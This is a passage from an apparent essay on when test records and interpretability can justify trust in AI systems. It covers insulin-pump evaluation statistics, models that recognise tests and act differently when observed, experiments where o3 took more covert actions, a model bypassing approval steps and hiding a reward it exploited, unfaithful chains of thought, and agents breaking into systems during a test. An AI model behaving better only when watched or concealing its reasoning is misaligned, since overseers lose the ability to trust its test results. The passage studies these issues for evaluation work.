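Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding. When a scientist defers to a human expert, some member of the community still understands the matter, and others can question that person. If nobody understands an AI result, the gap in understanding extends to the whole community. They propose labelling a finding "verified" if it has passed accepted checks, and "understood" only if people can also explain, defend and contest it.

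They would let doctors use a treatment that is verified but not yet understood, as doctors already do with lithium. Their objection is therefore more about what science would lose than about whether a patient should trust a result. But they also argue that people need understanding to anticipate and correct failures, including failures of the systems they rely on. This matters for trust because even a system with an excellent record may need repair when conditions change.

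### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Long before AI, scientists relied on instruments and colleagues they could not fully check. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can also be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that this requires a new kind of justification.

Users can trust some instruments without knowing the theory behind them, because a physical process guarantees the reading as long as the conditions are right. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, and that electron frees others until there is enough charge to detect. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, but they could learn from experience when a telescope worked, and the same process would operate the next night.

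Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. A computer simulation of a double pendulum, for example, approximately solves equations that have no exact general solution. Nobody checks every step, but people know the mathematical principles behind the method and the conditions under which they apply.

Unlike a Geiger counter, a deep-learning model has no physical law connecting its output to the thing it describes. It calculates its output with a function learned from data. Its developers can write down that function in full, but unlike a simulation's developers, they do not know what principles it embodies or where those principles stop working. Since Duede wrote, researchers have traced a few general mechanisms, such as the one a small language model uses to add months, but these account for a tiny part of what such models do.

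The rules for trusting experts do not fit AI models either. According to Duede, experts are reliable because they have good reasons for their claims. Trusting them also involves expecting them to be honest and to act with others' interests in mind. A model may be right as often as an expert without having such reasons, and it has no honesty to rely on.

Tests support broader conclusions when something keeps a system's performance stable from one case to the next. Astronomers could learn by trial when their telescopes worked because glass bends light in the same way every night. A network is less stable, since its output can change completely after an alteration that people would ignore, as the toaster patch showed. AlphaFold2 gets some stability from biology, because proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes. A correct prediction for one protein is therefore some evidence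 about its relatives. The subjects a chatbot may be asked about, such as tax, medicine and car repair, have no comparable connection.

### From the model to the patient

Dykstra discusses an update to an automated insulin delivery system, on which engineers, doctors, patients and regulators all depend. Suppose the update changes a neural network that sets the doses, and an evaluator independent of the manufacturer tests the update. The patient cannot understand the network, and perhaps nobody fully can. Her trust can still be warranted if each person in the chain knows certain things.

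| Person | What this person must know | What this person can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What data trained the network, what the update changed, which faults are known, and what limits prevent an extreme dose | Tracing every step of a calculation |
| Evaluator | How often the system makes serious errors, including when glucose is low, the sensor is noisy or the connection fails | Knowing how to build the network |
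| Doctor | Which kinds of patient the tests covered, how large the remaining risk is, and whom to tell about a problem | Repeating the tests |
| Patient | Why the doctor and evaluator deserve trust, which warning signs matter, and how to stop the pump | Understanding the network or the statistics |

Someone who thinks that an expert must understand the system would also require the developer to explain the rule by which the network sets doses, at least well enough to predict where it might fail. Dykstra's own standard is less demanding. It accepts partial understanding if people state its limits, support it with evidence others can inspect, make someone responsible for it and keep it up to date. People must also be able to act on that understanding, so it would not be enough for the evaluator to list a fault in a report that no doctor reads.

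The doctor's position is the most awkward. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though such systems are often very reliable. If so, the doctor cannot tell the patient that she knows tonight's dose will be right. But she can know that the system made a serious error in, say, 1 in 10,000 doses during testing, and that patients with older pumps did worse. That is enough for the patient to decide whether to use the system, much as patients decide whether to take a drug.

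Each person must also base their judgement on what the previous one found. Suppose the evaluator did excellent work, but the doctor recommends the pump only because a sales representative praised it. The pump is good, but the patient's trust in it is unwarranted because the doctor would have given the same advice about a bad one.

Warnings also have to pass along the chain. Suppose a later update makes the network give too much insulin when the sensor is noisy. If the evaluator has a 90% chance of detecting the fault, a warning has a 90% chance of reaching the doctor, and the doctor has a 90% chance of reaching the patient, then the patient has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, chance of hearing about it. In more than a quarter of such cases, she would go on trusting a pump that had become dangerous. If the evaluator could alert patients directly, with the same 90% chance of reaching them,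 her chance of being warned would rise to 81%.

The patient can make one check without relying on any of these people. She can prick her finger and measure her blood glucose with a separate meter, which may reveal a wrong dose even if everyone else missed the fault. She can't use this check to predict how the pump will behave during an illness or a lost connection. For that she depends on the evaluator, who can test only some of the situations she will meet.

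## How far good behaviour in tests supports trust in new situations

An evaluator may run hundreds of tests on an insulin pump without seeing a wrong dose. How much this shows about the doses patients will receive depends on the number of tests and how closely they resembled actual use.

### How low a failure rate tests can establish

Suppose the pump has a probability p of giving a dangerous dose, and the evaluator runs n tests. If the tests are independent of each other and representative of actual use, the pump will pass all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator finds the 95% upper bound on p by setting this probability to 5%:

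(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the bound is therefore about 1%. This means that a pump with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, not that the failure rate is 95% likely to be below 1%. If the pump failed one of the 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

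Showing that a failure rate is very low takes far more tests. It takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. A computer can simulate three million doses quickly, but the evaluator would also need three million realistic cases and a way to recognise a wrong dose in each. In 1993 the software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates that some safety-critical software must meet, such as one failure per billion hours of flight. By the same formula, establishing that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340 years with 1,000 copies of the software running at once.

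Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources than its task needs, each in six wordings. If 180 good answers were independent, the bound on the model's failure rate would be about 1.7%. But a model that answers one wording well will probably answer the other five well too. Kaplan therefore counts questions rather than wordings, which raises the bound to 9.5% for a model that answers all 30 well.

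### Situations that the tests left out

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's test cases and the cases it handles in use. Suppose that all 300 tests of the pump used a sensor in good condition, but 5% of real doses depend on a noisy one. The tests bound the failure rate at 1% for good sensors but did not cover noisy ones. In the worst case, every dose based on a noisy sensor is wrong, and the overall failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Tests can also overstate the failure rate in use if evaluators deliberately choose hard cases.

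The evaluator can test noisy sensors separately if she thinks of them, but conditions can also occur together. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a noisy sensor, a fever or recent exercise, have 1,024 possible combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 307,200 tests.

Knowing how the pump works can reduce this number. If the software never uses the time of day, for example, the evaluator doesn't have to repeat every test at night. This knowledge can also suggest tests that she would otherwise miss. An evaluator who suspects that a network relies on the word "portable" in X-rays, for instance, can test it separately on X-rays without that word. An intrinsic ground can therefore extend what a track record supports. For a general-purpose language model, evaluators cannot even list all the conditions, since users bring it tasks that nobody considered.

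### Updates that replace the tested version

A test result applies to the version that evaluators tested, and developers often replace that version. One consequence is what Hatherley calls "update opacity", where even expert users cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) explain in *Update Opacity* how this undermines reliance that users have built up over time. A doctor who has spent a year learning when to overrule a program may apply those lessons to a new version with different weaknesses. Information about the change may not exist, or it may be in technical documents that she has no time to read.

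The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that smaller changes can also affect how people should use a system, for instance by making it less accurate for one group of patients. They propose that developers monitor several properties of the system and tell users when a change passes a set threshold. They prefer this to announcing every update, which would give users too much to read, and to stopping updates, which may leave the system less accurate as conditions change.

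This would warn the doctor that her experience may be out of date, but not give her a track record for the new version. Developers can carry over some of the old evidence by running both versions on the same cases. Suppose the two versions give the same dose in 98% of a large representative sample. If the old version failed at most 1% of the time, the new one fails at most about 3% of the time, even if every changed dose is wrong. Evaluators can lower that figure by checking the doses that changed.

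Language models are harder to compare because a small change in training can affect unrelated behaviour. Kaplan cites research by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

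Kaplan's own experiments show that even a careful comparison can miss a change. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Llama 3.1 8B, which answers without reasoning, behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which normally reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected until 90% of its training advice was harmful. With its reasoning switched off, however, it also behaved worse with each increase. The reasoning apparently overrode tendencies that the training had changed. The model was not planning harm and then hiding it, since its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers.

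Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and results from tests run with reasoning on may not apply to a model running without it. Kaplan deliberately caused these changes in two small models, so the experiments do not show how often they result from ordinary updates.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, its test results could be unrepresentative even if the tests covered every situation users will meet.

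Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it fails with probability p when it takes a situation to be real, each test reveals a failure with probability 0.1p. After 300 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on p is the solution to (1 − 0.1p)^300 = 0.05. This is about 10%, instead of the 1% it would be if the model recognised none of the tests. About 30 clean tests that the model didn't recognise would give the same 10% bound.

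This calculation assumes that:

- the tests the model does not recognise are representative of actual use
- the model never fails in a test it recognises
- the model never mistakes actual use for a test
- the evaluator notices every failure

If the model mistook 30% of real cases for tests and behaved well in those too, the bound on its overall failure rate in use would fall to about 7%. If recognising a test prevented only half of failures, the bound on p would be about 1.8%. More generally, if a model recognises a share r of tests, and recognition prevents a share s of failures, the bound is about 3/(n(1 − rs)). The problem is therefore serious only if models recognise many tests and behave much better as a result.

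In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They gave the models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from actual use, and asked questions such as whether someone would use the output or score it. The models' AUC, which here measures how well they ranked test transcripts above those from actual use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each company's family of models, the newest one tested did best.

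The share of tests that a model recognises at an AUC of 0.89 depends on how many false alarms it raises, so it need not be 89%. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from what any company's model normally receives. The result also depended on which model had taken part in the conversations, because every model judged those with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Most importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question on its own.

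Smaller models are worse at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some of this ability was only a response to format. On another dataset, which included real requests written like benchmark questions and tests written casually, the best AUC was 0.622, and several models that had done well on the first dataset fell to about chance.

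### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Nayan and colleagues also varied how they presented harmful requests to 35 of these models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when a request came with a statement that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the statement said that the situation was real. Both statements may have made the models more cautious, so the lower compliance under grading does not necessarily show that they behave better when observed.

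Different measures of evaluation awareness were mostly unrelated across the models. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant: the one between how well a model recognised tests and how it responded to different framings. A single awareness score is therefore little help in deciding how far to discount a model's test results.

Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that statements in a model's reasoning that it is in a test had little effect on its behaviour, as both Kaplan and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) report. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites a comparison of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between conditions.

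Other experiments found larger effects. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and measured how often it took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

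If o3 behaves in actual use as it did with the reasoning removed, its test results understated covert actions by nearly half. At the same ratio, 300 clean tests would give a bound of about 1.8% instead of 1%. This correction is substantial but far smaller than the tenfold one in the imagined case. The effect may differ in other models. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that adjusting models' awareness of tests changed their safety behaviour by different amounts and in different directions.

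Models may recognise a test without saying so, which makes Knecht and colleagues' finding less reassuring. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this recognition in the activations and responses of six open models. In every model, they found a pattern of activations that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the activation pattern hardly predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

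Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use a certain programming notation more often in tests than in use. They replaced parts of one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests, but the model still used the notation 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points. The experiment shows that a model's silence about tests is poor evidence that tests don't affect its behaviour. It does not show that ordinary models behave differently in tests, because the researchers trained these models to do so.

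### Suppressing the internal signs of awareness

Developers can try to estimate how a model would behave without this awareness by suppressing the internal patterns associated with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes such an experiment.

The researchers found one pattern by comparing the model's activations on prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed with its activations on prompts about an agent that does not. They found two more patterns with prompts about testing and monitoring. They then slightly weakened one pattern at a time while the model went through 200 simulated scenarios, chosen partly because the model had often mentioned tests in them. As a control, they did the same with five irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving.

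Weakening the pattern for behaving differently when observed had the clearest effect. The model mentioned tests significantly less and misbehaved significantly more. It was more willing to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify, to bypass approval steps, and to cooperate with misuse. It still rarely tried to gain power or preserve itself, and rarely helped with weapons. The other two patterns had smaller and less consistent effects.

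This is some evidence that the ordinary tests made the model look better than it is, but it does not show by how much. The irrelevant patterns had comparable or smaller effects on misbehaviour, so some of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model. The test-awareness patterns may also represent other things. Anthropic notes that weakening one of them may change how friendly and conversational the model is.

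It is also unclear whether suppression makes the model behave as it would in actual use. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes two interpretations that Anthropic gave of similar results for that earlier model. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggested. Or asking whether a situation is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also ask this with real users, and suppression would make it behave worse than it normally does.

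The later card offers some evidence about the second interpretation. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may affect whether the model acts on concerns more than whether it notices them. If so, the model can recognise misuse without this awareness but is less likely to refuse. It is unknown whether the model would also think it was being tested if a real user made the same request.

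Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases where the model's internal states suggested that it thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse, yet it complied. A model might comply because actions in a test have no real consequences. METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also concerned serious misbehaviour during a test.

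### Realistic tests, monitoring and internal measurements

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real cases. Anthropic built some scenarios for Mythos 5 from actual programming sessions and found less awareness of being tested in them than in invented scenarios. On one internal measure, the scenarios built from real sessions looked no more like tests than real sessions did. Two other measures, including the model's own rating when asked, still clearly distinguished them from real sessions.

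Some tests make a model suspect it is being tested, however carefully evaluators prepare them. In one scenario, a purchasing assistant has to find and buy weapons-grade nuclear material. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a model's awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the setting is, so adding convincing emails and files may not help. Anthropic observes that the model's suspicion matters less if a real request of this kind would make it equally suspicious, since the test would then reflect actual use. Anthropic cannot tell whether it would, because it lacks a reliable supply of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

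Monitoring after release uses real cases rather than imitations, and it can cover far more cases than testing. For each model, Anthropic's automated audit consists of about 720 investigations, most containing many conversations. Even if all 720 were independent and representative and found no failures, they would only put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Evaluators would need about 30,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

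However, a monitor counts only the failures it detects. If it catches half of them, n uses with no detected failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6/n rather than 3/n. Monitoring also finds failures only after they have happened. That may be acceptable for a program that misfiles letters, and a hospital can limit the harm from a new diagnostic tool by starting with a few closely supervised patients. But it is not an acceptable way to find out whether a system would help someone start an epidemic.

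Internal measurements could reveal that a model is aware of being tested even when it does not say so. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% in which the model mentioned it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared activation patterns, the model's own ratings, and a method that translates activations into text. All three distinguished tests from real use, but the correlations between them were small. They may measure different kinds of awareness, or some may be inaccurate.

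Most outside evaluators cannot make such measurements. Apollo Research argues that they should receive a model's full reasoning, its internal activations, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own tests suppress the model's awareness of being tested, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. This resembles Seth and Sankarapu's proposal for internal evidence, but its purpose is more specific, which is to find out whether a model's test results apply outside the test.

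Apollo Research is right that questioning a model cannot settle this, and the o3 experiment was possible only because the researchers could edit the model's reasoning. Apollo also claims that evaluators must assume models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects results, which is stronger than the mixed evidence supports. That assumption is a reasonable precaution where a mistake could be catastrophic, but excessive for a test of whether a model can summarise a contract. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often. Deeper access to the model might have allowed the evaluator to reach a verdict.

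### Which contracts a track record can support

A track record gives good support to a contract that covers a specific task and allows a known failure rate. Suppose a company wants a model to sort customers' letters with no more than 1% errors. It can choose 300 letters at random from last month's post, check the model's answers, and repeat the test after each update. Because these are real letters that reach the model in the usual way, even a model that is very good at recognising tests could not tell this one from normal work. The support weakens if customers start writing about something new, such as a product recall, so the company should keep checking a sample.

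Medical programs can meet the same conditions, although their failures do more harm. The MASAI trial supports trusting the program it tested to help radiologists read mammograms from similar women, provided they use the same version and procedures. Evaluators can thoroughly test an insulin pump controlled by a neural network under known conditions, but the acceptable rate of serious errors may be too low for any practical number of tests to confirm. Engineers can then add a simple mechanism that blocks extreme doses, whatever the network recommends.

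Tests give weaker support to a contract to refuse dangerous requests, because people trying to break it search for wording that works and reuse it, rather than choosing requests at random. If 300 attempts fail, similar attempts may fail too, but a determined attacker's success rate could still be above 1%. Failed attacks are stronger evidence if the attackers were skilled, had plenty of time and knew how the safeguards worked.

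Tests give the least support to claims that a system will never seek to escape human control, or will behave safely with much more power than anyone has yet given it. Evaluators have no representative cases to sample, the acceptable failure rate is extremely low, and a model might recognise that the cases they invent are tests. A clean record is still useful evidence against frequent and open misbehaviour. But to rely on such a claim, people would also need evidence about what happens inside the system, or limits on what it can do if the claim is false.

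## Whether explanations of a model's reasoning are true, and whether they help people

Sound evidence about a system's inner workings can fill some of the gaps that tests leave. An explanation gives a person an intrinsic ground for trust only if it describes the process that actually produced the output and the person can use it to tell good outputs from bad ones. Some explanations meet only one of these requirements. For example, a complete record of a network's calculations is true but useless to a doctor, and a fluent paragraph may persuade her even if it is false.

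Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve a goal such as making more accurate decisions. Sun treats plausibility, or how coherent and understandable an explanation seems, as a separate quality.

### Reasons that models put into words

One of Sun's examples is a program that checks factual claims against evidence. Some explanations highlight the words that most affected the verdict, such as "Rodney" and "California". Researchers can find these words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the output changes, but a list of single words doesn't show how they interact. "Rodney" may matter only because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. An explanation in full sentences can describe this connection. However, a language model generates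 those sentences the same way it generates any other text, so they may give plausible reasoning that the model did not use to reach the verdict.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, so it is more likely to explain the answer faithfully than reasons written afterwards. But experiments have repeatedly found it incomplete. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors, and the answers often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues put misleading hints into prompts, and models followed the hints without mentioning them. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models trained to reason also rarely mention the hints they use.

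*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises a more recent experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin. They trained probes on a model's activations to predict whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read all the reasoning. In these experiments, much of what determined the answer was present before the model wrote its first step. The results may not extend to long problems, where a model needs its written steps to reach an answer.

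A model's reasoning can also look responsible while hiding a change of task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of three models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source but often did not. GPT-4o's reasoning was mostly about the structure of the document and never mentioned that the model was departing from its instructions. Claude Sonnet's reasoning was often about safety instead of its assigned task, and a reader who had not seen the instructions would be unlikely to notice the change. When a model explicitly reasoned towards following the source, it almost always did so.

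Even correct reasoning may not determine a model's decision. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that, in tests on cancer cases, models named the correct next step in their reasoning but did not choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. A chain of thought is still worth reading, because a doctor who read it could notice this mismatch. People should worry if it mentions a bad reason, but should be only weakly reassured if it doesn't.

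### How natural language autoencoders work

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to avoid relying on what a model writes about itself by translating its activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. An activation, h, is a long list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one layer and one point in a text. The two copies process it as follows:

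1. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, z, made up of a few short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to reproduce h. We can write its attempt as R(z).

The researchers train both copies to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation and the attempt:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

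The reconstruction loss L is easier to interpret when compared with L₀, the loss from always guessing the average activation. The fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. For three Claude models, the autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the error from guessing the average remained.

The loss does not require z to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it read each text. Training on these summaries alone brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training reduced the loss while penalising the verbaliser for departing too far from the original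 style. The descriptions therefore sound like accounts of thinking partly because the verbaliser learned its style from Claude's guesses about thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

To test whether a description identified something that affects the output, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a poem, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The description of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

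When they added enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd. Completely replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description did not change the rhyme. These results are good evidence that the description picked out something connected with the plan, but they give little reason to think it captured the whole plan.

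### Invented details and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one case, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They could inspect this data directly, so the finding did not depend on the descriptions being accurate.

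In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and reported that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which traces how internal units influence an output, supported this account.

In a further experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adjusted the activations to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This avoids a weakness of the poem experiment, where adding "mouse" to the description might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. But the model's behaviour depended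 on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the publicly available version.

The descriptions often contain invented details. When a text was about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring points in the text. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any resulting hypothesis with another method. Auditors can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they have no similar record of what the model was thinking.

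### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description is the wrong test of whether the description explains it. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If someone replaced the rest with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

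The evidence mostly supports this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the training worked, rather than that the descriptions were good. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed much information that Dingeto knew the activations contained. But it suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on a description's general topic.

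Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which might suggest that the loss rewards truth. They also found that deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that we would expect both results if the loss rewards closeness to the right topic, since true claims about a text are usually the closest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only claims about the text, so their results do not show whether the loss favours true claims about the model's reasoning.

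Training for longer does not reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased in other models as the descriptions became more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that all its measures improved early in training, but some later declined even as reconstruction kept improving, so a better reconstruction score can accompany a less useful explanation. For instance, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem.

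These problems have partial remedies. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which another language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate without much loss on most other measures, although longer training made them vague. Chen trained the verbaliser to convey the range of activations that fits a description, rather than a single activation, which reduced the growth of unsupported details. Both remedies mainly improve claims that researchers can check against the text.

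Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal information that a model does not report when asked. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of each writer in a set of essays. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. So the descriptions can reveal accurate information, even though training never directly rewards them for being true.

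The descriptions are less good at revealing causes. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers asked an AI system to predict whether changing part of a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the three activation-reading tools they tested improved the predictions over using the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where there was one. Someone who wants to know how a system will behave in a new situation needs that causal information.

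### Replacement networks and claims about causes

Other methods check explanations by intervention, which tests faithfulness more directly. Researchers suppressed the units for preeclampsia in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way, but those units belonged to a second network that imitated the model. Such a network can explain the model only if it imitates the model well on the inputs that matter.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these networks are when someone rewords a sentence. In their example, the most active units for a sentence about growing a dangerous microbe suggest "pathogen". After a small change of wording, the most active units suggest "workplace culture", so a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

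One study compared the 20 most active units before and after a sentence was reworded, using replacement networks for five families of small models. In the least stable network, built for GPT-2, only about 8 or 9 of the 20 remained at the worst layer after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 2 remained after the whole sentence was rewritten. A network for Gemma 2 2B was more stable, with about 15 remaining after the synonym change and 10 after the full rewrite.

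Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a defined range. They calculated an upper limit on how far a replacement network's output could differ from the output it imitates when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. Training one of GPT-2's replacement networks to reduce this limit lowered it by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 units could be proven to stay active.

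Part of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-synonym replacements, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's processing does. Some of the changed explanations may therefore have been faithful. Still, the study shows that an auditor should not assume that an explanation of one sentence applies to another with the same meaning.

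Interpreting an intervention also requires assumptions. If suppressing a unit changes an answer, the unit might normally produce that answer, or the suppression might have disturbed something else. In a study by Makelov and colleagues, changing activations in the direction that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect on behaviour, but so did changing them in a different direction. The expected effect therefore did not prove that the researchers had found the right mechanism.

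Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims should state the assumptions behind them and test at least one. They examined ten prominent papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions. Five treated a measure of success as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partly. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but it used only titles, abstracts and basic details, where few authors would list their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the counts do not show how common the omission is, though their logical point does not depend on the counts.

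### The 53-point gap

Even a correct reading of a model's internal state may not enable anyone to fix its mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 53-point gap from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which Konrad and colleagues cite when they argue that inspection should not decide whether people may use a system. Basu, Patel and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, 400 short descriptions of patients. Physicians had judged that 144 of the patients were in danger, and the model flagged 65 of these (45.1%). A probe of the model's activations distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982. The gap is the AUC, expressed as 98.2, minus the 45.1% of dangerous cases that the model flagged.

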